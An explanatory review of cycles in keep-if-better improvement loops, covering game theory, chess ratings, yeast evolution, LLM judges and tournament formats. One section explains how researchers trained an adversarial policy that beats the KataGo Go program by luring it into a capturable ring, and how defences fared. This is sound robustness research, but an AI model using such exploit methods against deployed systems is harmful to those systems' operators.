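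In the earlier record, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. The equilibrium gives a, b and d a third each, so they form the top cluster and c is alone in the next one, even though c beats d. The researchers prove that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one, but this does not hold for every pair of members.

They applied the method to nine games. Eight were small board games:

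- Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Hex on a 3×3 board
- tic-tac-toe, and a version in which completing a line loses
- Connect Four

For each of these, they generated about 1,000 players from standard search algorithms, varying how far ahead the players searched and the random numbers they used. The ninth data set contained the results of games among 900 StarCraft II players from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. In all nine, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller towards the weakest and strongest players.

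The choice of players influences this shape. For the board games, the researchers added players that try to lose, which helps fill in the narrow bottom. The AlphaStar players came from a process that trained later players to beat earlier ones, so the early ones look as if they were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that this data set describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft II itself.

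Large clusters do not always mean real cycles. When the researchers added random noise to results determined only by a score, the clusters grew considerably. Some games also have a different shape. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, the clusters keep growing as play gets stronger.

### How large a population has to be

A keep-if-better loop holds one player, but some training methods hold a population. Czarnecki and colleagues study an idealised game whose players fall into layers. Every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. From bottom to top, the layers get larger and then smaller. In each round, a newcomer that beats every member of the population replaces one of them. They prove that this process always reaches the top layer if the population is at least as large as the largest layer.

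The main reason is that a newcomer can't come from a layer below the best current member, because it would lose to that member. If the population already contains a whole layer, the newcomer can't come from that layer either, because it would have to beat itself, so it must come from a higher layer.

This size is sufficient but not always necessary. If the largest layer is rock, paper and scissors, the theorem's population size is three, but two is enough. With a population of one, the process can go around that layer forever. With two, such as rock and paper, nothing in the layer beats both, so the next newcomer has to come from a higher layer.

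The theorem also assumes that training can always find a newcomer that beats the whole population, if one exists. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, there is no simple way to learn the size of the largest layer without examining the entire game, and anyone able to do that could solve the game directly.

The researchers tested how population size affected training on their nine sets of players. Each run started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a player that beat the population on average. If several players qualified, they chose the weakest, to make the test harder. Small populations cycled in every game. Larger ones reached a higher level before they began to cycle, and above some critical size, nearly all runs reached the best player. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a single player was enough in a game with a pure score.

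In a spinning-top game, a keep-if-better loop may have the most trouble at middle skill levels, where the cycles are largest. A loop that starts with strong players, for example because its program first learned from human games, may avoid those levels.

### Records from chess and Xiangqi

The players in that study were all computer programs. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human chess, using more than a billion games from two online databases. They grouped players by Elo rating, calculated the average result between each pair of groups, measured the Nash clusters and counted the cycles of three. Both measures peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. When they repeated the population experiment on these groups, training reached the top with populations of 50 or more.

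These cycles are among rating groups, not among players or styles. In any such cycle, some lower-rated group must outscore a higher-rated one. That could reflect a real clash of styles, but it could also be chance, especially between neighbouring groups. The method counts any positive average as a win, however small.

The narrow ends may also be partly a product of the method. When two groups had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that the Elo formula predicts. Those predictions can never form a cycle among themselves, so missing games make a group look less cyclic. Games are scarcest at very high and very low ratings, so this effect would be strongest there.

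Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles help explain why many players get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700, because improving there means learning to beat many different styles. Their evidence is that the most common ratings fall in the range where cycling peaks. But Lichess, one of the two sites, gives every new player a rating of 1500, which would put many players in that range even without cycles.

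Evidence from a self-play program is more directly relevant to keep-if-better loops. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and reports a cycle among three of its successive versions, labelled black, red and blue. Each pair played at least 100 games.

| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| black | red | 62% |
| red | blue | 54% |
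| blue | black | 63% |

(Their text names red as the winner of the last pair, but red cannot both lose to black and beat it.)

The cycle depends on red's 54% win rate against blue. If blue is actually slightly better than red, the three versions rank consistently as blue, black, red. In 100 games between equal players, a given player wins at least 54 about 24% of the time. The other two results are more than two standard errors from even. If red and blue had played 1,000 games, a 54% win rate would have been about 2.5 standard errors from even.

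Li and colleagues also analysed more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi with the rating-group method and found the same spinning-top shape. They had far fewer games than the chess study, so chance and missing pairs are a bigger concern.

### A cycle in Go

The clearest cycle in a game involves margins far too large to be luck. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo by playing it against a fixed copy. The second program learned only from its own moves and could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

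Their first attacker got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring of stones, not because of cycles in who beats whom.

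A Go program's search is measured by how many visits it makes to possible future positions before each move. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used ten million visits, the attacker won 72% of 50 games, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

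The attacker is nevertheless a terrible Go player. It loses to human amateurs, and others confirmed that even novices can beat it. This gives a cycle in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

The evidence that KataGo beats amateurs is indirect but hard to doubt. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals, and KataGo beat ELF OpenGo. But this evidence applies only to people who play ordinary Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

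All three wins would easily pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test. A loop using that test could replace an amateur-level program with KataGo, KataGo with the attacker, and the attacker with the amateur-level program again. KataGo's training had not exposed the weakness, despite using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues used a different kind of proposer, one that searched for anything that would beat one particular incumbent, whereas KataGo's self-play was meant to improve its play in general.

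The result also shows a limit of the spinning-top model. In the idealised game behind the population theorem, every cycle lies within a single layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with the amateurs it easily beats. Nash clustering also puts the amateurs, KataGo and the attacker in one cluster, with nearly equal weights in the equilibrium. The model's narrow tip suggests that strong players rarely form cycles with one another. The result does not contradict this, because the attacker is not strong in that sense.

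### Defences against the Go attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise in the attack. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

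Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence ran for nine rounds, each time training the program against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved program. The other replaced KataGo's neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often attackers trained against each defended program won.

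| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program. The attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of its games against the program at the highest search budget.

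Most of the attacks used some form of the ring, but one instead led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

Over the nine rounds, each new version of the program usually beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 visits. If the researchers had measured progress only against past opponents, the program would have seemed nearly secure by the end, but a new attacker could still beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues had noted more generally in 2019 that a player that seems inferior to all the others may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

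Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a program completely. The obstacle in their experiment was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence.

### Yeast that loses to its ancestor

In natural selection, new variants normally have to beat only the organisms around them. To test for a cycle, researchers have to bring back an ancestor that has died out, which they can do in laboratory experiments by freezing samples along the way.

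Buskirk and colleagues studied yeast from an experiment in which about 600 populations grew for 1,000 generations in a sugar-rich broth. In one population, they noticed that a late cell line unexpectedly lost to the ancestor. They then took cell lines from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and had each pair compete from several starting proportions. The line from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and the line from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than the one from generation 335. But the line from generation 1,000 often lost to the ancestor, even though it would have been about 5% fitter if these advantages added up.

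The explanation is a virus inside the yeast cells. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast and also gives its host immunity to the toxin. By generation 335, the virus in this population no longer made the toxin but still gave immunity. By generation 1,000, the immunity was gone too. Losing it did no harm at the time, because none of the surrounding cells made the toxin any more. But the ancestor still made the toxin, so it poisoned these descendants.

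Buskirk and colleagues confirmed this by removing the virus from the ancestor. The line from generation 1,000 then won from every starting proportion, with an advantage of 4.3%. The yeast's own genes had improved, but the late line had lost a protection that mattered only against the virus-carrying ancestor, which it no longer met.

Losing the toxin gave the yeast no measurable benefit. The change spread because the viruses inside each cell were competing with one another. When the researchers put the original virus and a defective one into the same cells, the cells lost the ability to kill in every line, and in most lines the defective virus took over completely. So selection was acting on both the viruses and the yeast, and the viruses that won inside the cells eventually left the yeast vulnerable.

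The experiment also shows why a cycle in contests need not make a population go in circles. The ancestor's toxin works well only when there are enough ancestors to produce it, so the late line wins if it starts with a large enough share of the population. A few ancestral cells that appeared in a late population would therefore die out, and evolution would not return to the ancestor in this way. Neither type can invade the other from small numbers, which breaks one of the conditions for a fitness score, that if one type can't invade a second, the second can invade the first.

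It is not clear how common such cycles are, because Buskirk and colleagues traced the full sequence of contests in just one population. Among 142 populations, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill by generation 1,000, but that alone does not make them vulnerable to the ancestor. Only about 10% had lost both the toxin and the immunity, as the population with the cycle had.

Before this study, the best-known example came from Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams, who reported in 1983 that yeast grown with limited sugar sometimes lost to its own ancestors. Buskirk and colleagues doubt that the winners were ancestors of the losers. Paquin and Adams counted four complete replacements of the population in 245 generations in one type of yeast and six in 305 generations in another, or one every 50 to 60 generations. But even the most beneficial mutations known under such conditions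 would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of that size. Buskirk and colleagues think that several lineages coexisted and that the cycle was among them. Such a cycle would still be real, but it would not show that a series of replacements had led to a worse competitor.

A test in bacteria found no such effect. In 2002, Arjan de Visser and Richard Lenski studied one population of *E. coli* that had evolved for 20,000 generations. They took samples from every 1,000 generations and had them compete with five lines from different stages of the experiment, in 315 contests. The results agreed well with predictions based on each sample's fitness against the original ancestor, so a single score described the population's history well.

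## When the test is a language model's judgement

Essays, prompts and business plans have no test as definite as the result of a Go game or a count of which of two yeast strains grows faster, so many loops ask a language model which of two versions is better. Researchers have measured how often these judgements form cycles, but mostly for answers from different models and much less for the successive versions that a loop produces.

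### How often the verdicts form cycles

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a language model judges other models' answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models at a time, had a judge compare each pair of answers, and counted the instructions on which the verdicts were intransitive. The judge compared each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

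| Gaps in quality among the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two large gaps | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, then small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, then large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Two small gaps | 8.4% | 20.9% |

Coin flips would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so the weaker judge was only slightly more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish good answers from bad ones, so its verdicts depended on biases such as a preference for one position. Averaging over both orders cancels most of a position bias, and what remains may be close to random.

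With the stronger judge, cycles were most common among models of similar quality. This is a problem for a keep-if-better loop, because the challenger is usually a close variant of the incumbent. But each row of the table comes from a single set of three models, and both judges date from 2023. The newer models that Chawla and colleagues tested also violated strong transitivity.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. They calculated win rates for every pair among 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and none of the 1,140 triples formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order. The win rates still did not fit a single score perfectly, because the models' ranking depended on which of them was the common opponent.

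Small samples can also create cycles among contestants that have a clear order. In *Game Arena* (2026), eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies. The full record contained no cycles, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two each on average.

A gate that averages hundreds of verdicts is therefore much safer than one that relies on a few. The loops described below use three examples or three judges per decision, because each verdict costs money.

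Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Back to Blackwell* that asking a judge about separate criteria instead of overall quality reduces intransitivity but does not eliminate it. A loop still needs a single decision, and combining the criteria to reach one can create new cycles, as it did with Gordienko and colleagues' evaluation metrics.

Zhang and colleagues train a language model to do well against similar models on whichever criterion it currently does worst on, rather than on a combination of the criteria. The resulting model outperformed those trained with the other methods they tried. This approach works for training because the goal remains well defined when the verdicts are cyclic, but a loop that has to accept or reject one challenger can't use the approach directly.

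### A pairwise gate for prompts and programs

Several systems use a language model to decide whether a loop keeps a change. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), a model compares the outputs of a new prompt with those of the best prompt so far, and the loop keeps the new prompt if the model prefers the new outputs.

*Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) applies the idea to failed mathematical proofs. Ordinary refinement replaces the current attempt with each revision, even if the revision fixes one error and introduces others. The proposed loop instead keeps whichever attempt looks more likely to succeed after further work. A cycle might waste time, but it could not cause a bad proof to be accepted, because a compiler checks the finished proof.

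Prompts for open-ended tasks have no such final check. The loop used by Liu and colleagues compares the outputs of an old and a new version on three examples per round. The judge labels the new version's output better or worse on each example, and the gate accepts the new version if it wins at least as many verdicts as the old one.

The rule accepts ties, but three better-or-worse verdicts can't produce one. In one variant, the judge can also call an example a draw, so one win, one loss and one draw are enough for acceptance, as are three draws.

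Three verdicts are not much evidence. If a slightly worse version wins on 45% of examples, the gate accepts it about 43% of the time. But the system adds accepted versions to a pool and keeps the old ones, so a bad acceptance does less harm than in a loop that holds a single incumbent, where the better version would be lost.

Liu and colleagues tested the gate inside GEPA, a prompt optimiser that normally accepts changes by score. They compared pairwise versions with the original GEPA on four tasks, using five language-model set-ups for each. In all 20 comparisons, the best pairwise version did at least as well as the original.

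However, this result takes the best of six pairwise versions in each comparison. If all seven methods were equally good, the best of the six would still come out ahead by chance in six of every seven comparisons, or about 17 of 20. The results for the individual versions are more informative.

| Pairwise version | Higher than GEPA | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Focus | 17 | 0 | 3 |
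| Judge sees examples with scores | 13 | 1 | 6 |
| Soft Elo | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| Plain Elo | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| Judge sees only the outputs | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Judge sees examples without scores | 8 | 0 | 12 |

Adaptive Focus did well on its own, with an average gain of about 3 percentage points. It tells the judge to assess either the final answer, the answer and its reasoning, or overall quality. Another call to a language model chooses a new instruction every ten rounds. It still uses scores on labelled examples to decide which version to change next.

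Soft Elo uses no scores while it runs. It gives each version a chess-style rating, compares every newcomer with its parent and three other members of the pool, and favours highly rated versions as parents. Its average gain was only 0.6 points, and its results varied a lot between runs. On HotpotQA, a question-answering task, three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 57.6%, 68.4% and 61.2%.

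Liu and colleagues also use labelled data at the end. For every method, including Soft Elo, they report the test score of the version that did best on 12 to 30 labelled validation examples. So the experiments do not show how good the last accepted version would be if no scores were available.

On programming tasks, the pairwise gate produced a better final result than having the same judge score each program separately in eight of ten comparisons, with one tie and one loss. It beat the systems' own evaluators, which run the programs, in only four of the ten. Pairwise judging seems to be a good substitute for scores a model guesses, but a weaker substitute for scores measured by running the programs.

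The main experiments measure accuracy and do not test for cycles. Adaptive Focus would be especially worth checking, because a judge whose instructions change during the run might produce a cycle even if each instruction alone gave a consistent order.

### Autoreason

A loop for improving written documents provides a more direct test, since its author did compare a late version with an earlier one. The pseudonymous SHL0MS (2026), in *Autoreason*, starts each pass with the incumbent text and produces two challengers. The three candidates are:

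- **A**, the unchanged incumbent
- **B**, a revision by a model that has read another model's list of A's faults
- **AB**, a third model's combination of A and B

Three judges then rank the candidates without knowing which is which. Each judge is a new instance of the model that has not seen the earlier work. First place earns three points, second two and third one. The candidate with the most points becomes the incumbent, and ties go to A. The loop stops once A has won two passes in a row.

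This rule never replaces A with a text that a majority of the three judges rank below it. Suppose two judges put A above AB. A then leads by at least one point on each of their rankings, and the third judge can give AB a lead of at most two points. AB can therefore at best tie, and ties go to A. So a majority of the judges rank each accepted text above the incumbent, as in an ordinary keep-if-better loop with a committee as comparator.

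SHL0MS first ran Autoreason on five writing tasks with the language model Claude Sonnet 4, including a plan for launching a product and a remote work policy. All five runs reached the stopping point. A panel of seven judges compared the results with those of four simpler methods, which rewrote the same starting text 15 times and always kept the latest version. Autoreason averaged 27.8 points out of 35 and came first on three tasks. The best simpler method, which alternated between criticism and revision, averaged 22.4.

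Each pass of Autoreason takes about six calls to the model, so on one task SHL0MS ran the criticism-and-revision method for 90 passes to roughly match Autoreason's total calls. The criticism-and-revision text scored 16 points out of 21 after 15 passes but only 11 after 90, while Autoreason's text scored 15. The gate seems to have prevented the decline caused by accepting every revision, but stopping the simpler method early worked just as well.

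The gate helped most when a weak model did the writing and a stronger one did the judging. With Claude Haiku 3.5 as writer and Sonnet 4 as judge, every final judge ranked Autoreason first on all three tasks. The simpler rewriting methods did worse on average than the unrevised first draft, and some of them cut more than half of the text. But the final judges were also copies of Sonnet 4, and no people rated the texts, so the perfect result mainly shows that the loop produced text its own judge preferred.

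### One cycle in 91 passes

The five runs had 91 passes in all, and SHL0MS found a cycle in the judges' majority verdicts in only one of them. The paper describes this as near-perfect transitivity.

That description is too generous, because the format makes cycles rare whatever the judges think. Each judge has to give a ranking, so no single judge can produce a cycle. Three judges who ranked three texts at random would produce a cycle in only 1 pass out of 18, or about five times in 91 passes. The chance of at most one cycle in 91 passes would be about 3.5%. The result is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that the judges were more consistent than chance.

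More importantly, the count covers only cycles among the three texts in a single pass, so it would miss a cycle that takes many passes.

SHL0MS made one comparison across passes, in the run on the product launch plan. The incumbent had won twice in a row by pass 15, but the loop continued. A panel of seven judges later preferred the text from pass 15 to its descendant from pass 25 by 6 to 1, even though every change between them had won a majority of the judges at the time.

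One possible explanation is a true cycle, in which the judges prefer each version to the one before it but prefer the first to the last. For example, a judge might like each added detail but dislike the much longer document that results.

Noise could produce the same record. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of preferring the incumbent when it is better. A majority of three independent judges would still choose the worse challenger about 35% of the time. With two challengers per pass, the loop could easily accept several changes for the worse over ten passes, as in Hu and Tang's experiments with small selection sets.

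The two kinds of panel also had different tasks. During the run, the judges ranked three closely related texts, while the final panel chose between two texts separated by ten passes of editing. A model may respond to different features of the texts in each task. If so, the final verdict and the earlier ones come from different comparators.

The 6–1 result may also be partly luck. Seven coin flips split 6–1 or 7–0, in either direction, one time in eight. Judges that are copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes lopsided votes more likely. Chance is enough to explain this case, and a larger panel would have to repeat the accepted comparisons between passes 15 and 25 to rule it out.

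### Fifty passes to last place

Noise is a less convincing explanation for the result with a stronger model. SHL0MS ran the loop with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the design of a notification system, and the loop had not stopped after 50 passes. The incumbent survived only six of them. The combined version, AB, won more than 30, typically with eight or nine points out of nine, so the judges were nearly unanimous.

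All seven judges then ranked the final text last in a comparison with the four simpler methods. It received 7 points out of 35, the lowest possible score.

SHL0MS added a second model to check whether each judge's ranking reflected quality or just length and detail. The checks almost always confirmed the preference for the new version, and the incumbent won only one pass in 15. SHL0MS concludes that each verdict was locally correct and the problem was gradual drift, which no single comparison could detect.

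This would be like the editor who keeps accepting clearer texts with more and more errors. The checks don't show that the verdicts were correct, though, because the checking model may share the judges' bias toward longer or more detailed text.

It is also unclear whether the text got worse. The final panel compared it with other methods' results, not with its own earlier versions. A text can improve for 50 passes and still come last if the others improve more. The best hint of a decline is that every judge preferred the result of the method that made only minimal changes to the same starting text.

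But a second panel did not repeat that verdict. When it ranked seven texts, the results from the original loop and the cautious method finished at the bottom, with 11 and 12 points out of 49. Differences between panels are evidently large enough to turn a unanimous result into a near tie.

So the 50-pass run is consistent with a long cycle but does not demonstrate one. With little extra work, the same judges could have compared the final text with the starting text and with the incumbents after, say, 10, 20 and 30 passes.

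### Stopping without quality

SHL0MS tested several ways to make the loop with the stronger model stop. The one that worked was requiring a challenger to beat the incumbent by a margin of at least two points. The loop stopped at pass 15 with this margin alone, and at pass 17 when the margin was combined with the other remedies.

In the comparison of seven texts, the version with the margin scored 23 points out of 49 and the combined version scored 26. Both beat the original loop's 11, but the three more active rewriting methods, which had no gate, scored between 39 and 43.

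Requiring a margin blocks narrow wins, but most of the wins the judges awarded in this loop were wide. In the run that stopped at pass 15, challengers had replaced the incumbent 12 times. The rule made an incumbent more likely to survive twice in a row, but it did not check the direction the text had been moving.

Surviving twice in a row is weak evidence of quality, even without a margin. In the five runs with Sonnet 4, the incumbent won 24 of the 91 passes, or 26%. If every incumbent had that chance of surviving each pass, regardless of its quality, two wins in a row would take about 18 passes on average. The five runs did average 18 passes, although one continued past its stopping point. With the stronger model, the incumbent survived only 12% of passes. At that rate, two wins in a row would take about 78 passes on average, so it is unsurprising that the loop was still running after 50.

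Where the loop stops can therefore depend mostly on luck. SHL0MS also found that 94% of the runs later replaced the incumbent after it had won a single time.

Changing the task helped more than changing the judges. When the task was a 500-word pitch based on eight fixed facts, the loop with Sonnet 4.6 stopped at pass 10 and came first with 30 points out of 35. A word limit removes one of the main ways a text can drift. The loop also came first on a 500-word policy and third on a 600-word incident report. But when SHL0MS repeated the policy task five times, none of the runs stopped within 25 passes, so constraining the task does not reliably make the loop stop.

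Whether such a loop stops also depends on the model. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six language models rewrite their own standing instructions, test the new versions in conversation, and decide when to stop. Each model had nine runs. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped in all nine, usually after one to three changes, while GPT-4o stopped in one. In a run that Stroganov extended, GPT-4o reached version 101 and was still adding material.

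Stroganov's models judged their own work, so when they stopped depended as much on their tendency to leave a text alone as on the quality of the text. The study includes a blind comparison of sampled versions with their immediate successors, with each pair presented in both orders. This checks individual changes well, but it can't detect a long cycle.

### King of the hill, Swiss and round robin

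Several candidates are often available at once, and how they are paired then matters. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) compared three tournament formats in a system that writes reward functions, the programs that score a learning agent's behaviour. The system starts with ten reward functions and trains agents on each. A model that can interpret images then compares pictures of two agents' behaviour at a time and picks the better agent. The winners guide the next changes to the reward functions.

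A king-of-the-hill contest is one pass of a keep-if-better loop through a fixed list. A round robin compares every candidate with every other. A Swiss tournament, common in chess, has a fixed number of rounds and mostly pairs candidates with similar results so far.

| Format | Matches among ten candidates | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|
| King of the hill | 9 | $2.97 |
| Swiss, five rounds | 25 | $8.48 |
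| Round robin | 45 | $15.40 |

The researchers first applied all three formats to the same agents at two stages of training. At the early stage, the Swiss and round-robin tournaments produced the same winner, but king of the hill produced a different one. At the later stage, the Swiss and round-robin tournaments had the same top three, while the king-of-the-hill result still depended on the format.

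Each format then guided the rest of the search. With the Swiss format, the system judged the task solved after two rounds of assessment. King of the hill needed six rounds, produced a weaker agent, and cost more in total, even though its tournaments were cheaper. The round robin did well but cost more than the Swiss tournament.

The Swiss format produced an even better final agent than the round robin. Triantafyllidis and colleagues do not take this as evidence of better judging, because the two formats had agreed on the top three. After the first choice, each search went through different changes and training, so luck could explain the difference.

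King of the hill can fail to pick the best candidate even when there is no cycle. The judge picked the agent with the higher measured success in 169 of 180 comparisons, or about 94%. If it is right 94% of the time in every match, independently, a best candidate that comes first in the list survives only about 57% of the time, because it has to win nine matches in a row. If the best candidate comes last, it has to win only one match and survives 94% of the time. The average over all positions is about 72%.

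In a round robin, one wrong verdict against the best candidate takes away only one of its nine possible wins, so it can still finish first. Playing more matches therefore protects against noise as well as the effects of list order. The researchers did not count cycles in the WATERFALL experiments, so the results don't show how much of king of the hill's trouble came from noise and how much from cyclic verdicts.

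Placing a newcomer in an existing ranking doesn't require comparing it with every model. Xu and colleagues start with an opponent near the middle, then choose opponents closer and closer to the newcomer's apparent level. With 20 models, this takes about five matches instead of 19, and they report nearly the same rankings as from a round robin. The method relies on mostly consistent verdicts, because one misleading early result can send the search to the wrong part of the ranking.

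A full tournament is practical when it replaces something that takes more resources. In autoresearch, where testing a change to machine-learning code requires a training run, Ji and Ding use a language model to compare five proposed changes before running any of them. The model judges each of the ten pairs in both orders, which takes 20 calls, and a change gets credit for a pair only if it wins both times. The system then tests the highest-ranked changes. A cycle in the model's verdicts could make the system test the wrong change first, but the training run would still measure that change's result.

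### Fitting ratings to many verdicts

Another approach is to treat each verdict as noisy evidence about a candidate's quality. In *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes many solutions to a problem in parallel and then judges random pairs of them. The system fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts, giving each solution one score, and selects solutions in each generation by these scores. Duel-Evolve also fits ratings to many comparisons by a language model.

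This has an advantage over a gate based on one comparison. A solution that wins one lucky match gains only a little, because its rating also depends on its other matches and on how good its opponents were. Two solutions that have never met can still be ranked through shared opponents.

Ratings can't form a cycle, so they always give the system an order. But if the judge's preferences are truly cyclic, that order may come from how often the judge compares each pair. Suppose B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each 60% of the time. If the judge compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted ratings are about equal. If it compares A with C much more often than the other pairs, the ratings rank A first, B second and C last, even though B usually beats A and C usually beats B.

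Random pairing makes such an imbalance unlikely in a large sample. A system that deliberately compares some pairs more often, for example to separate the leading candidates, needs to check whether the ratings still predict the individual results. If they predict that A will beat B but B keeps winning, more verdicts of the same kind will not fix the ranking.

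## Comparing the challenger with more than the incumbent

The basic loop accepts a challenger after any win, however narrow, over a single opponent. The acceptance rule can instead require a wider win or test the challenger against more candidates. Such rules prevent some cycles but not others, and they all add work to the loop.

### Requiring a larger margin

If the loop requires a minimum win rate, it can repeat a cycle only when every win in the cycle meets that minimum. Suppose B wins 70% of its games against A, C wins 65% against B, and A wins 58% against C. A 60% requirement blocks the change from C back to A, so the loop stops at C. A 55% requirement allows all three changes. To break a cycle, the requirement has to be higher than the lowest win rate in it, which nobody knows in advance.

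If the comparator is a panel of judges, each with a fixed and consistent ranking of all the candidates, then no cycle of k candidates can have more than (k − 1)/k of the votes on every link. As with the mixture condition for three candidates, each judge's ranking has to disagree with at least one of the cycle's k links, so the vote shares of the links add up to at most k − 1. If every link had more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, the total would be more than k − 1.

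Requiring the challenger to win more than (k − 1)/k of the votes rules out cycles of k or fewer candidates. To rule out cycles of three, the requirement must be more than two thirds. Exactly two thirds is not enough, because in Condorcet's committee of three, each candidate in the cycle beats the next by two votes to one. A 55% requirement still allows cycles of any length from three up.

Longer cycles are still possible under a two-thirds rule. Suppose four judges rank the candidates, from best to worst, as DCBA, CBAD, BADC and ADCB. Then B beats A, C beats B, D beats C and A beats D, each by three votes to one. The loop can go around all four, but no three of them form a cycle that passes the rule, because A and C tie, as do B and D.

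The table shows the trade-off for a panel of seven. The last column assumes each judge independently has a 60% chance of preferring the challenger.

| Votes required | Shortest possible cycle | Chance that the challenger passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3 candidates | 71% |
| 5 of 7 | 4 candidates | 42% |
| 6 of 7 | 7 candidates | 16% |
| 7 of 7 | none | 3% |

Only requiring unanimity rules out cycles of every length, but it also blocks nearly all the challengers that most judges would probably prefer. The guarantee holds only if the same judges keep the same rankings throughout the run, and a panel of language models that ranks the candidates anew each round does not meet this condition. Requiring a margin can make a loop with such a panel stop, as it did in Autoreason, but the result may not be good.

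The bound does not generally apply to win rates in matches, because it assumes that each voter ranks all the options, and a game may involve no such ranking. In rock, paper, scissors, every link in the cycle has a win rate of 100%. The links between KataGo, the amateurs and the attacker are also too lopsided for a two-thirds rule to block. A Go player's moves depend on the opponent, so there is no single ranking behind the results. The bound does apply to three dice with no numbers in common, because each roll of all three ranks them. Such dice can't form a cycle in which every win probability is above two thirds.

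### Remembering old opponents

A loop can also test challengers against earlier incumbents. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) traces how researchers who evolve two populations against each other gradually came to use opponents from further back. Karl Sims tested each newcomer against the best opponent of the previous generation. Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi used the best opponents of the last ten generations. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew's hall of fame permanently keeps the best individual of every generation and tests newcomers against a sample of them.

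A keep-if-better loop is strictest when it requires a challenger to beat every incumbent so far. The loop then can't return to an old candidate, and its incumbents can't form a cycle, but it may reach a point where no challenger qualifies.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano tested a hall of fame in simulations of two small wheeled robots. The predator won if it touched the prey in time. It had a camera, while the prey was twice as fast but could detect the predator only within a few centimetres. Each species had 100 individuals and evolved for 100 generations, and the researchers ran every experiment ten times.

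At first, each robot faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations. The two species went around a cycle of four steps:

- Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still near a wall.
- Prey that kept moving fast could escape predators that chased.
- Predators that waited could catch prey that moved fast.
- Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that waited.

In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, abandoned it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. A memory of ten generations was too short to prevent this.

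The researchers then kept the number of contests per robot at ten but drew the opponents at random from all previous generations. Both species now improved steadily against the full set of opponents from their run. In direct contests, robots evolved with this hall of fame tended to beat those evolved without it, though by less than expected from their steady improvement.

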